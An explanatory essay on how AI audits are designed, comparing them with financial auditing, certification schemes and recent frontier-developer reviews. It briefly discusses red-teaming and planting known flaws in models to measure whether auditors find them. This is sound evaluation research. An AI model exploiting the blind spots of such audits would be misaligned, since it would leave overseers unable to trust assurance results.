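# AI audits and third-party assessment: how they are designed and where they fall short

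## What an AI audit is and who takes part

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Audits are one form of assurance, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The practice is young, and people use the word "audit" loosely, both for statistical tests of hiring software and for investigations that involve going through a developer's internal records and interviewing its staff.

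In a recent third-party assessment, METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed one section of a February 2026 Risk Report by Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. The section argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic also gave METR non-public material. Part of Anthropic's case was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. It still agreed with the claim, based on its own tests of the model and the lack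 of any public account of the model automating a key field.

Accountants take their names for these parts from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants published it as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

| Part | Accountants' term | In METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Responsible party | Anthropic |
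| Auditor | Practitioner | METR |
| Reader | Intended user | The public, Anthropic's staff and its board |
| Subject matter | Underlying subject matter | The risk of catastrophe from models automating research |
| Auditee's claim | Subject matter information | The section of the Risk Report that rates this risk very low |
| Criteria | Criteria | Whether the section gives enough information and reasons soundly |
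| Evidence | Evidence | The report, non-public material, METR's own tests |
| Conclusion | Conclusion | The report's evidence is inadequate, but the risk is very low |

The *Glossary* (2009) of the international auditing handbook defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner expresses a conclusion meant to give intended users, other than the responsible party, more confidence in the result of measuring a subject matter against criteria. Newer wording, found in an Indian sustainability standard reproduced by TaxGuru, adds that the practitioner must aim to obtain "sufficient appropriate evidence".

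The criteria were the weak part of the METR engagement by this definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, lists what an outside review of a Risk Report should cover, including the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis. METR arranged its findings under such headings. But nothing specifies how much information is adequate, and another competent reviewer could have set a different standard. Anthropic also undertakes to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept to the framework's main procedural commitments. The criteria for that review are firmer. For example, Anthropic promises to send a Risk Report to its outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, which a reviewer can check by comparing two dates. But the review is also narrower, since Anthropic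 limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) reserve "audit" for more formal work, typically a check against legal obligations, and would call both exercises reviews. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They count METR's earlier examination (2025) of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. The broader usage seems more practical while nearly all such work is voluntary.

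### Audits and neighbouring activities

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. An audit may use both. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill. An auditor would check whether the developer had promised to run this test, whether 60% crosses a threshold in the developer's framework, and whether the safeguards the framework requires at that threshold are in place.

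In red-teaming, people attack a system to find out how it fails. It resembles penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected openings and chain small weaknesses together instead of working down a checklist. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there are none, because the result depends on the attackers' skill. Auditors can use red-teaming as evidence, but it is not enough on its own to show whether a company meets a standard.

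Certification is a statement that a product, process or person meets a standard, usually based on an audit. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard. Accreditation is a national body's confirmation that the organisations doing the certifying or testing are competent and impartial. In the United Kingdom, that body is UKAS. The UK government found in 2025 that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Customers therefore had little evidence of whether an AI auditor was competent.

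A regulator's inspection differs from all of these in its legal force. Inspectors can usually compel a company to open its records, and the regulator can penalise it for violations. An auditor has only the access that a contract or statute grants, and can normally only report findings. Government testers of AI models have so far been in a position closer to an auditor's. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested models before release with the developers' cooperation, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in this testing.

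### Who does the checking

In first-party work, a company checks itself. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic may well be right, but it wrote the rule, failed to meet it, assessed the failure and then relaxed the rule, so a sceptical outsider cannot tell whether it acted from good judgement or convenience. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a separate internal audit team, which puts some distance between the people who do the work and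 the people who check it, although both are still employees of the company.

In a second-party audit, a customer assesses the system, such as a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it. The bank has a strong interest in accurate findings, but only about its own intended use, and it has little reason to publish them.

A third-party assessor neither built the system nor buys or uses it, but it may still not be independent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have assessed each other's models even though they are direct competitors. Specialist evaluators often depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

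Third parties also differ in whether the developer invited them. An invited auditor can see confidential material, usually under a private contract, but Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. An uninvited auditor works from the public product and public documents, chooses its own question and publishes when it likes. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades developers on its own initiative. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". Anyone can check this by reading the frameworks, but it is much harder for an outsider to check whether a company follows its framework internally. Uninvited testers may also run legal risks where a product's terms of use forbid their tests, which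 is one reason Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for safety research done in good faith.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the accountancy firm MHA explains, the auditor gathers enough evidence to bring the risk of a material misstatement down to an acceptably low level. A misstatement is material if it could change a reader's decision. Suppose an auditor has checked whether a developer ran the safety tests it had promised. A conclusion with reasonable assurance might read:

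> In our opinion, the developer complied, in all material respects, with the testing commitments in its safety framework during the year to 30 June 2026.

For limited assurance the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion takes a negative form:

> Based on the work we performed, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer failed, in any material respect, to comply with those commitments.

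The two sentences look alike to a casual reader, but the work behind them differs. An auditor who signed the limited-assurance version might have read the developer's summaries and interviewed a few managers. To sign the reasonable-assurance version, the auditor would expect to pull a sample of test records, trace them to the models actually released, and perhaps rerun some of the tests. Even then, the auditor could have missed something, and financial auditors have a formula for breaking that risk into its sources.

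Both levels of assurance require criteria clear enough for the auditor to measure against. Much current AI audit work fits neither level. METR, for example, gave its opinion in ordinary prose, with reasons, and attached no level of assurance. A reader learns more from those reasons than from a standard sentence, but cannot easily compare the result with another auditor's.

### Governance, model and application

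In 2023 Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed a scheme for auditing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It distinguishes three things an audit can examine. Brundage and colleagues cite layered approaches like this one among the work they build on.

A governance audit examines how a company is run, including who may approve or stop a release, how staff report incidents, and whether the company keeps the records it should. It does not examine the technology itself. A developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because the required tests were poor.

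A model audit examines what the model itself can do and how it tends to behave, ideally before release. The auditor sees little of what happens afterwards, when other companies connect the model to tools, data and customers that nobody anticipated during testing. Tests of a model also don't show whether the developer protects it against theft or how the developer uses more capable models internally.

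An application audit examines the finished product in its setting, such as a program that ranks job applicants. This is the kind of audit closest to the people the system affects. But the auditor usually cannot inspect the underlying model, and the supplier may change that model soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if someone had audited the model too.

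Mökander and colleagues therefore wanted the audits at each layer to inform one another, so that an application auditor, for instance, could use the limits found in a model audit to decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, third-party assessments of frontier AI concentrated on technical systems, often just the models, with comparatively little focus on how companies manage risk.

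### From bias audits to frontier developers

Early AI audits mostly concerned discrimination, and outsiders did many of them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis programs and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. New York City began to enforce a law on bias audits of hiring tools in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework that same year, and 12 companies had one by May 2025 (Homewood and colleagues). These frameworks gave auditors of frontier developers something to audit against. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (GovAI) describes them as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers, under SB 315. In September 2026 six companies signed a White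 House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### What governments hope to get

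Dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The main attraction is that an auditor could provide expert judgement on facts that must stay confidential.

Forcing companies to publish more would only partly help. Some details of how a model could help someone build a weapon, or of how its safeguards work, would be useful to attackers, and other details are trade secrets. Much of what companies could safely publish would mean little to non-specialists. A regulator could demand the confidential material and read it in private, but it would need staff who could understand it. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep such people, and to keep pace with the technology. An auditor is supposed to solve these problems by reading the material under a duty of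 confidence and publishing a conclusion that others can rely on.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that private auditors keep power over AI oversight from resting with any single institution. A November 2026 PBS News report, *AP sources* (2026), lends this some weight. It said that staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office. But Brundage and colleagues do not want a purely private system either, and would have governments set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence and punish negligent work.

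The case for auditors assumes that they have expertise regulators lack, which is far from certain. UK assurance firms have told their government that they struggle to hire people with the full mix of technical, legal and governance skills. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves. Private firms may be able to pay more than a regulator, and an auditor with several clients can apply what it learns at one developer to the next. But auditors, governments and developers all recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

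## How financial auditing works and how far the comparison holds

Advocates of AI audits often point to financial auditing, in which outside accountants examine a company's yearly accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. Investors have relied on these audits for more than a century, and auditors follow a detailed written method. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the method for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them.

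### The steps of a financial audit

An auditor starts with a risk assessment to find where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. A bank balance is easy to confirm, but the value of a half-finished construction contract depends on management's guesses about future costs. The auditor also looks at the company as a whole. *AS 1101*, the PCAOB's standard on audit risk, mentions companies that are short of capital or in a declining industry, whose managers may feel pressure to manipulate the figures.

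The auditor then decides how big an error has to be to matter. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* adopts the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought that it significantly changed the overall picture. To plan the audit, the auditor has to turn this test into a sum of money. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, which gives $10 million for a company that earns $200 million. Smaller errors can add up, so the auditor sets a lower limit for each account, the "tolerable misstatement", which might be $6 million here. An error far below these limits can still matter, for example if it hides a conflict of interest, but the PCAOB concedes that it is usually impractical to design procedures to catch errors that are material only for qualitative reasons.

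The auditor next tests the company's internal controls. If a manager must approve every payment, for example, the auditor samples payments from across the year and checks for the approvals. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example in which an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items. That result may be enough to rely on the control, because if the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 good items in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If the auditor found two or more failures, the control would probably be too unreliable to use as evidence.

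The auditor also tests transactions directly, for instance by comparing recorded sales with invoices. In another of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds that they overstate the true figures by $3,000. The auditor scales this up to an estimated error of $60,000 for the whole account and compares that with the tolerable misstatement. A sample of recorded sales cannot reveal a sale that nobody recorded, so an auditor who worries about omissions samples shipping documents instead. Similarly, an AI auditor who sampled a developer's log of safety incidents would miss any incident that nobody logged.

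Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for some stated matter, and an adverse opinion means they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually for lack of evidence.

### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple formula to decide how much testing to do:

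AR = IR × CR × DR

- Audit risk (AR) is the chance that a material error exists and the auditor misses it.
- Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such an error arises in the first place, before any controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch it.
- Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's procedures then fail to find it.

The auditor chooses a target for audit risk, assesses inherent and control risk, and solves for detection risk. With a target of 5%, an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. Out of 100 accounts with these risks, 80 would start with a material error. The company's controls would catch 40 of these and the auditor 35 of the rest, leaving 5 undetected.

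The formula shows why auditors test controls. If the controls in this example were worthless, control risk would be 100% and detection risk could be no more than 6.25%. An auditor who relies on one random sample from an account in which 5% of items are wrong needs 41 items to have at most a 12.5% chance of missing the problem, and 55 to lower that chance to 6.25%.

The PCAOB's version splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons, such as this year's sales against last year's, miss the error and the risk that detailed tests miss it as well. If the comparisons would miss half of all such errors, the detailed tests in the first example could miss up to 25%. The PCAOB warns that the formula leaves out some relevant factors, and the inputs, such as a control risk of 50%, are professional judgements rather than measurements.

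### Which terms anyone can estimate for an AI model

How far the comparison with financial auditing holds depends on what the AI developer claims. A developer might claim that it ran every test its safety framework requires, or that its model will not cause a catastrophe.

| Term | Company accounts | "We ran every required test" | "Our model will not cause a catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Experience with similar accounts and earlier years | Roughly, from past lapses and time pressure | No past cases to count |
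| Control risk | Sample approvals and reconciliations | Sample sign-offs and test logs | Partly, by attacking the safeguards |
| Detection risk | Size of samples and quality of evidence | Same as for accounts | Partly, by planting known flaws |

The formula suits the claim about tests fairly well. The auditor can list the tests the framework requires and check whether the logs for a sample of them match the model the developer released. The estimates would be rough, as an accountant's also are.

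The claim about catastrophe is much harder to assess, because nobody has a frequency from which to estimate inherent risk, and red-teaming gives only a rough figure for control risk. Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting a flaw in a model and counting how many teams of auditors find it, but only for the kinds of flaw they know how to plant.

Audit risk could be high even if the auditor's overall detection rate is good, because detection risk in the formula applies only to errors that the company's own controls have missed. If an auditor's tests resemble the developer's, they will probably miss the same flaws. Suppose auditors miss only 12.5% of planted flaws overall, but half of those that the developer's tests missed. Audit risk in the example would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%, four times the target.

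The PCAOB's version also assumes that auditors pick a suitable test and recognise an error when they see one. That is reasonable when they are matching invoices to sales, but the choice of test may well be the weakest part of an AI model's audit.

### How the institution grew

British law required auditors before there was much of an auditing profession. An Act of 1844 made companies appoint auditors, who were often shareholders with no training in accounts. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856. After the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed with falsified accounts, Parliament made audits compulsory for new limited-liability banks in 1879, and it extended the requirement to companies generally in 1900. Accountants had meanwhile begun to organise, starting with a chartered society in Edinburgh in 1854.

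Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, raise a common worry about AI audit laws: Illinois requires audits from a profession that does not exist. They say that in every earlier case people first found a way to measure a new technology, then a profession formed around the measurement, and only then did markets trust it. But with financial auditing in Britain, the law came first, amateurs did the work badly, and the profession took half a century to catch up. Illinois may therefore get its auditors eventually, but the early audits could be poor. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in the profession they call for.

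By the mid-1920s, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already hired auditors. After the crash of 1929, Congress made audits compulsory for companies that sold securities to the public. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported roughly $20 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had neither inspected the inventory nor written to customers to confirm the debts, and the standards of the time did not require them to. The profession made both steps routine the following year.

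### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, a Texas energy company, used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. In November 2001 Enron lowered the profits it had reported for past years by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Its clients left, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but little of the firm remained by then.

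An Andersen partner who challenged Enron would have put $52 million a year in fees at risk, of which only $25 million was for the audit. The fees do not prove that Andersen compromised its judgement to keep them, but experiments on auditors' pay give more direct evidence that such pressure affects auditors' judgement.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying auditors, and limited a lead partner to five years in a row with the same client. Chief executives and chief financial officers now have to certify the accounts personally. Management must also report on the company's internal controls, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them.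 Above all, the Act created the PCAOB, which ended the profession's self-regulation of public company audits.

### What inspectors of auditors find

The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It picks audits, goes through the working papers and publishes a report on each firm. The most serious common finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

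| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG that an auditor can gather too little evidence about accounts that turn out to be correct, so these figures do not mean that 5% of Deloitte's clients have false accounts. The inspectors also mostly choose risky audits, so the rates are a poor guide to the average audit.

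The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a single year, and the reason is uncertain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates the probability of a drop that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The article suggests instead that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four firms' inspection reports were also dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The article says this may mean the board removed findings its staff had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a secret process.

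The suspicion seems reasonable but unproven. Deloitte's rate was 4% in 2020, so a very low figure has a precedent. But Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that its fines halved. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October 2026 PCAOB staff report that found continued improvement across a broad range of firms, but that report comes from the regulator whose strictness is in question. The rate is much worse for brokerage audits. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts it at 66% for those the PCAOB inspected in 2025.

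### Wirecard and the expectation gap

Wirecard was a German payments company that entered the country's leading share index in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had given it clean audit opinions for years. The Financial Times had published doubts about the company since 2015, and Germany's financial regulator had responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The Financial Times later reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of directly asking a Singapore bank about large sums Wirecard said it held there. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

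Better standards would not have helped much at Wirecard, because asking a bank to confirm a balance is already among the oldest procedures in auditing. An AI auditor who reads test results selected and supplied by the developer is in a similar position to EY. Brundage and colleagues say that only an audit at their highest assurance level could rule out significant deception by the developer, and that nobody can yet perform one. The Wirecard case suggests that an ordinary financial audit would not reach that level either.

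Many investors were shocked that an auditor could miss a fraud of this size. Accountants speak of an "expectation gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check. An English judge tried to narrow it in 1896 by ruling that an auditor is a watchdog and not a bloodhound. The profession has sometimes widened it. *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a PCAOB speech on the history of auditing, describes how the American accountant Charles Waldo Haskins recommended audits around 1900 so that "any mistakes of management or errors of judgment may be discovered". Modern auditors don't promise this, and a company that makes terrible decisions can still receive a clean opinion if it reports them accurately.

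In 1993 the accounting scholar Brenda Porter traced the gap to three causes. Sometimes auditors fall short of their standards, as EY did at Wirecard. Sometimes the standards require less than the public could reasonably expect, as at McKesson & Robbins. And sometimes the public wants something no audit could deliver, such as a promise that a company will not go bankrupt. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only the last calls for educating the public. Auditors have at times blamed public expectations too readily, especially about fraud. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* makes clear that an auditor's duty to look for material errors covers deliberate ones.

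AI audits are likely to produce a wide gap between what an audit checks and what people think it checks. Under the Illinois law, as Malackowski and Malackowski describe it, an outside party checks whether a developer followed its safety plan. Someone who hears that a chatbot's developer has "passed its audit" may well conclude that the chatbot is safe, even if the plan was weak.

### What carries over

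The comparison with financial auditing holds best for confidential access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, penetration testers and product laboratories under controlled terms. METR's work with Anthropic shows that an AI developer can do the same. A leak would be more serious, however, because a copied model could circulate indefinitely, whereas leaked accounts soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, and using AI to summarise material that even those members may not see.

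Financial auditors also have legal leverage that AI auditors mostly lack. A listed company needs an acceptable audit opinion to meet its filing duties, so it can hardly refuse to give the auditor access to its books. The 2026 Accounting Today column *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* argues that AI developers keep so much secret that an accountant would have to issue a disclaimer of opinion. That may be right for an opinion on a whole AI system, but a disclaimer only hurts a company if somebody insists on a proper opinion, and a developer that brings in an auditor voluntarily can end the engagement.

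Control testing also carries over, though less completely than accountants suggest. The same column answers the objection that AI moves too fast to audit by arguing that a bank's auditor checks the system that processes transactions, rather than examining millions of them. It says an auditor of AI would examine the training objectives, the evaluation criteria and the "reward model", which scores a model's answers during training.

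This is a good reply for a developer's procedures. An auditor can check who approved a release, who can copy the model, and whether a misuse filter was running on a given day. But a training objective is not a control in the accountant's sense, because nobody can read it and infer how the model will behave in a new situation. A bank's auditor who knows that the software adds correctly can infer that the totals are right. Even then, the auditor would test some balances directly, and the PCAOB's worked table assumes that no control is completely effective.

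In principle, financial auditing's independence rules could apply to AI audits almost unchanged. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties to developers, and want a waiting period for people who move between the two in either direction, much like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But it is hard to find enough people who qualify. Malackowski and Malackowski say that specialist AI evaluators often have research relationships with developers, which they call "the one arrangement the statute forbids". By their own account, however, the statute, an Illinois law, forbids a shared financial interest, and an unpaid research partnership may not count as one. The big accounting firms have conflicts too. In 2024, for example, PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT for businesses.

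Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The PCAOB's record is encouraging in that the public can see which firms do poor work, but it also shows that improvement is slow. Two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors still faulted about a quarter of the audits they examined at the four largest firms. A change of government was then enough to put the inspectors' own independence in doubt. The PCAOB can fault a firm for skipping a step because a written standard requires it, but an AI equivalent would have to write most of its standards first.

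Personal sign-off would be the easiest feature to copy. In the United Kingdom, the partner in charge of an audit signs the report in their own name. In the United States, the firm signs, but since 2017 it has had to name the partner in a public filing. A signature puts more pressure on auditors who could lose a licence, but Malackowski and Malackowski note that Illinois has not set up a licence, registry or disciplinary board for AI auditors. Naming the auditors would still let readers find out whose earlier audits had proved reliable.

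### What does not carry over

Accountants work from agreed rules, so two auditors who examine the same lease can look up how the company should have recorded it. AI has no comparable rulebook yet. Accounting Today's *Building the architecture before the crash*, a later column in the same series, proposes filling part of this gap with materiality. A known weakness in an AI system would be material if a reasonable professional would not have relied on the system after learning of it. This works quite well for an accountant deciding whether to trust a tax tool, but it gives no common unit for adding up different harms, such as a wrong tax answer and help with a cyberattack. Nearly everything that matters in AI safety is qualitative, and the PCAOB says auditors can rarely plan for qualitative materiality.

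The four types of audit opinion also fit AI less closely than the column suggests. The column would give an adverse finding to a system whose developer set its own materiality threshold without outside review. In accounting, the auditor sets the threshold for the audit, and an adverse opinion means that the accounts are wrong. But a developer could set its own threshold and still describe its model accurately.

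Accounts also contain checks that have no counterpart in AI. In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records every transaction in at least two accounts, and the totals must balance. More importantly, outsiders hold matching records. If a company claims to have cash in a bank, the bank should have a record of it. The Philippine banks exposed Wirecard's false claims when they said that its accounts did not exist. Nobody outside an AI developer holds matching records of its safety tests, and a test that the developer deletes may leave no trace. A cloud provider's bills could confirm how much computing power a training run used, but such outside records are rare. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless somebody records events as they happen. Such records would help, but if only the developer holds them, they are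 weaker evidence than a letter from a bank.

AI systems also keep changing, whereas a financial auditor examines a year that is already over. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer updates the model or people use it differently. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions fail. They also suggest combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring. This seems sensible, but it is a different service from an annual audit and needs funding throughout the year.

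Auditors' methods work poorly for rare disasters. Finding no failures in sixty items is good evidence against a failure rate of 5%. But a tester would need about 300,000 representative conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of a failure that happens once in 100,000. A 5% audit risk is also tolerable in finance partly because investors can spread their money over many companies and survive a few bad audits. A 5% chance of missing a catastrophe that affects everyone would be alarming, because that risk can't be spread.

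Finally, the people harmed by an AI system are often not parties to the audit contract. Financial auditors work for shareholders, who elect the board and can sue, and the legal test of materiality refers to a reasonable investor. Even lenders have had trouble suing careless auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold an auditor liable for negligence to a lender that was not its client. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack has even less connection to the auditor. It did not choose the auditor, has probably never seen the report, and might want much stricter testing than the developer's investors would pay for. Shareholders can press for better financial audits out of self-interest, but a hospital in this position depends on a law or a regulator to require better AI audits.

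### Certification of aircraft and medical devices

Unlike financial auditors, aviation and medical-device regulators must approve a high-risk product before its maker can sell it. The manufacturer of a large aircraft has to show that any failure that would cause a crash is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. Significant design changes need fresh approval, and independent investigators study crashes. The US Food and Drug Administration also lets makers of AI-based medical devices get advance approval for a defined set of later changes, which partly solves the problem of products that change after approval. These systems aim to protect passengers and patients, so in that respect they suit AI better than financial auditing does. But aircraft engineers can calculate such small risks because they know how often parts fail and how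 the parts fit together, and nobody has that knowledge of a large AI model. Certifiers can also depend too much on the companies they oversee. The US aviation regulator left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

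## Choosing what to audit and the standard to audit against

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. Its staff spend one afternoon on a weak test, find nothing and release the model. An auditor who holds the developer to its own promise would pass the developer. An auditor of its management procedures would probably do the same if someone had planned, approved and recorded the test. An auditor of its information security would not examine the test. An auditor applying a law that requires developers to keep such risks low would first have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

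All four could do careful work and still give readers very different impressions of the same model. The criteria largely determine what an audit can conclude, and in a voluntary audit the auditee usually picks them.

### What a pass proves

A developer's own safety framework is the most specific standard available for severe risks from frontier models. An audit finding that the developer followed it shows that the developer kept its public promises during the period audited, but not that those promises were good enough. The developer can also change them, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the interval between its evaluations.

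ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. Managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check their own management system and correct its faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons. A certifier examines the management system, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns each year for a smaller check. The certificate shows that the company has a working process for finding and handling AI risks, within a scope that the company defined. It also matters whether a national body has accredited the certifier. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Schellman, a US audit firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025, and a developer willing to take far greater risks could earn the same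 certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. People often mention it alongside ISO/IEC 42001, but an organisation cannot pass or fail it. NIST issues no certificates and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. An auditor can use the framework as a list of topics, but someone still has to decide what counts as meeting each one.

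SOC 2 is a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A clean Type 2 report is good evidence that, for example, former employees promptly lost their access to customer data. It provides no evidence about what an AI model tells customers, so a company whose chatbot invents court cases could still receive a clean report.

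AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is meant to fill this gap by testing the product. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering by the AICPA and AIUC that pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification and includes quarterly retesting. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments. Retesting makes sense because products keep changing, but a developer could still replace the underlying model the day after a test and leave customers relying on an old result for almost three months. A pass shows only that the agent recently withstood a particular set of attacks. The agent might still fail against other attacks or in a customer's own set-up, and the tests were never meant to determine whether the underlying model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

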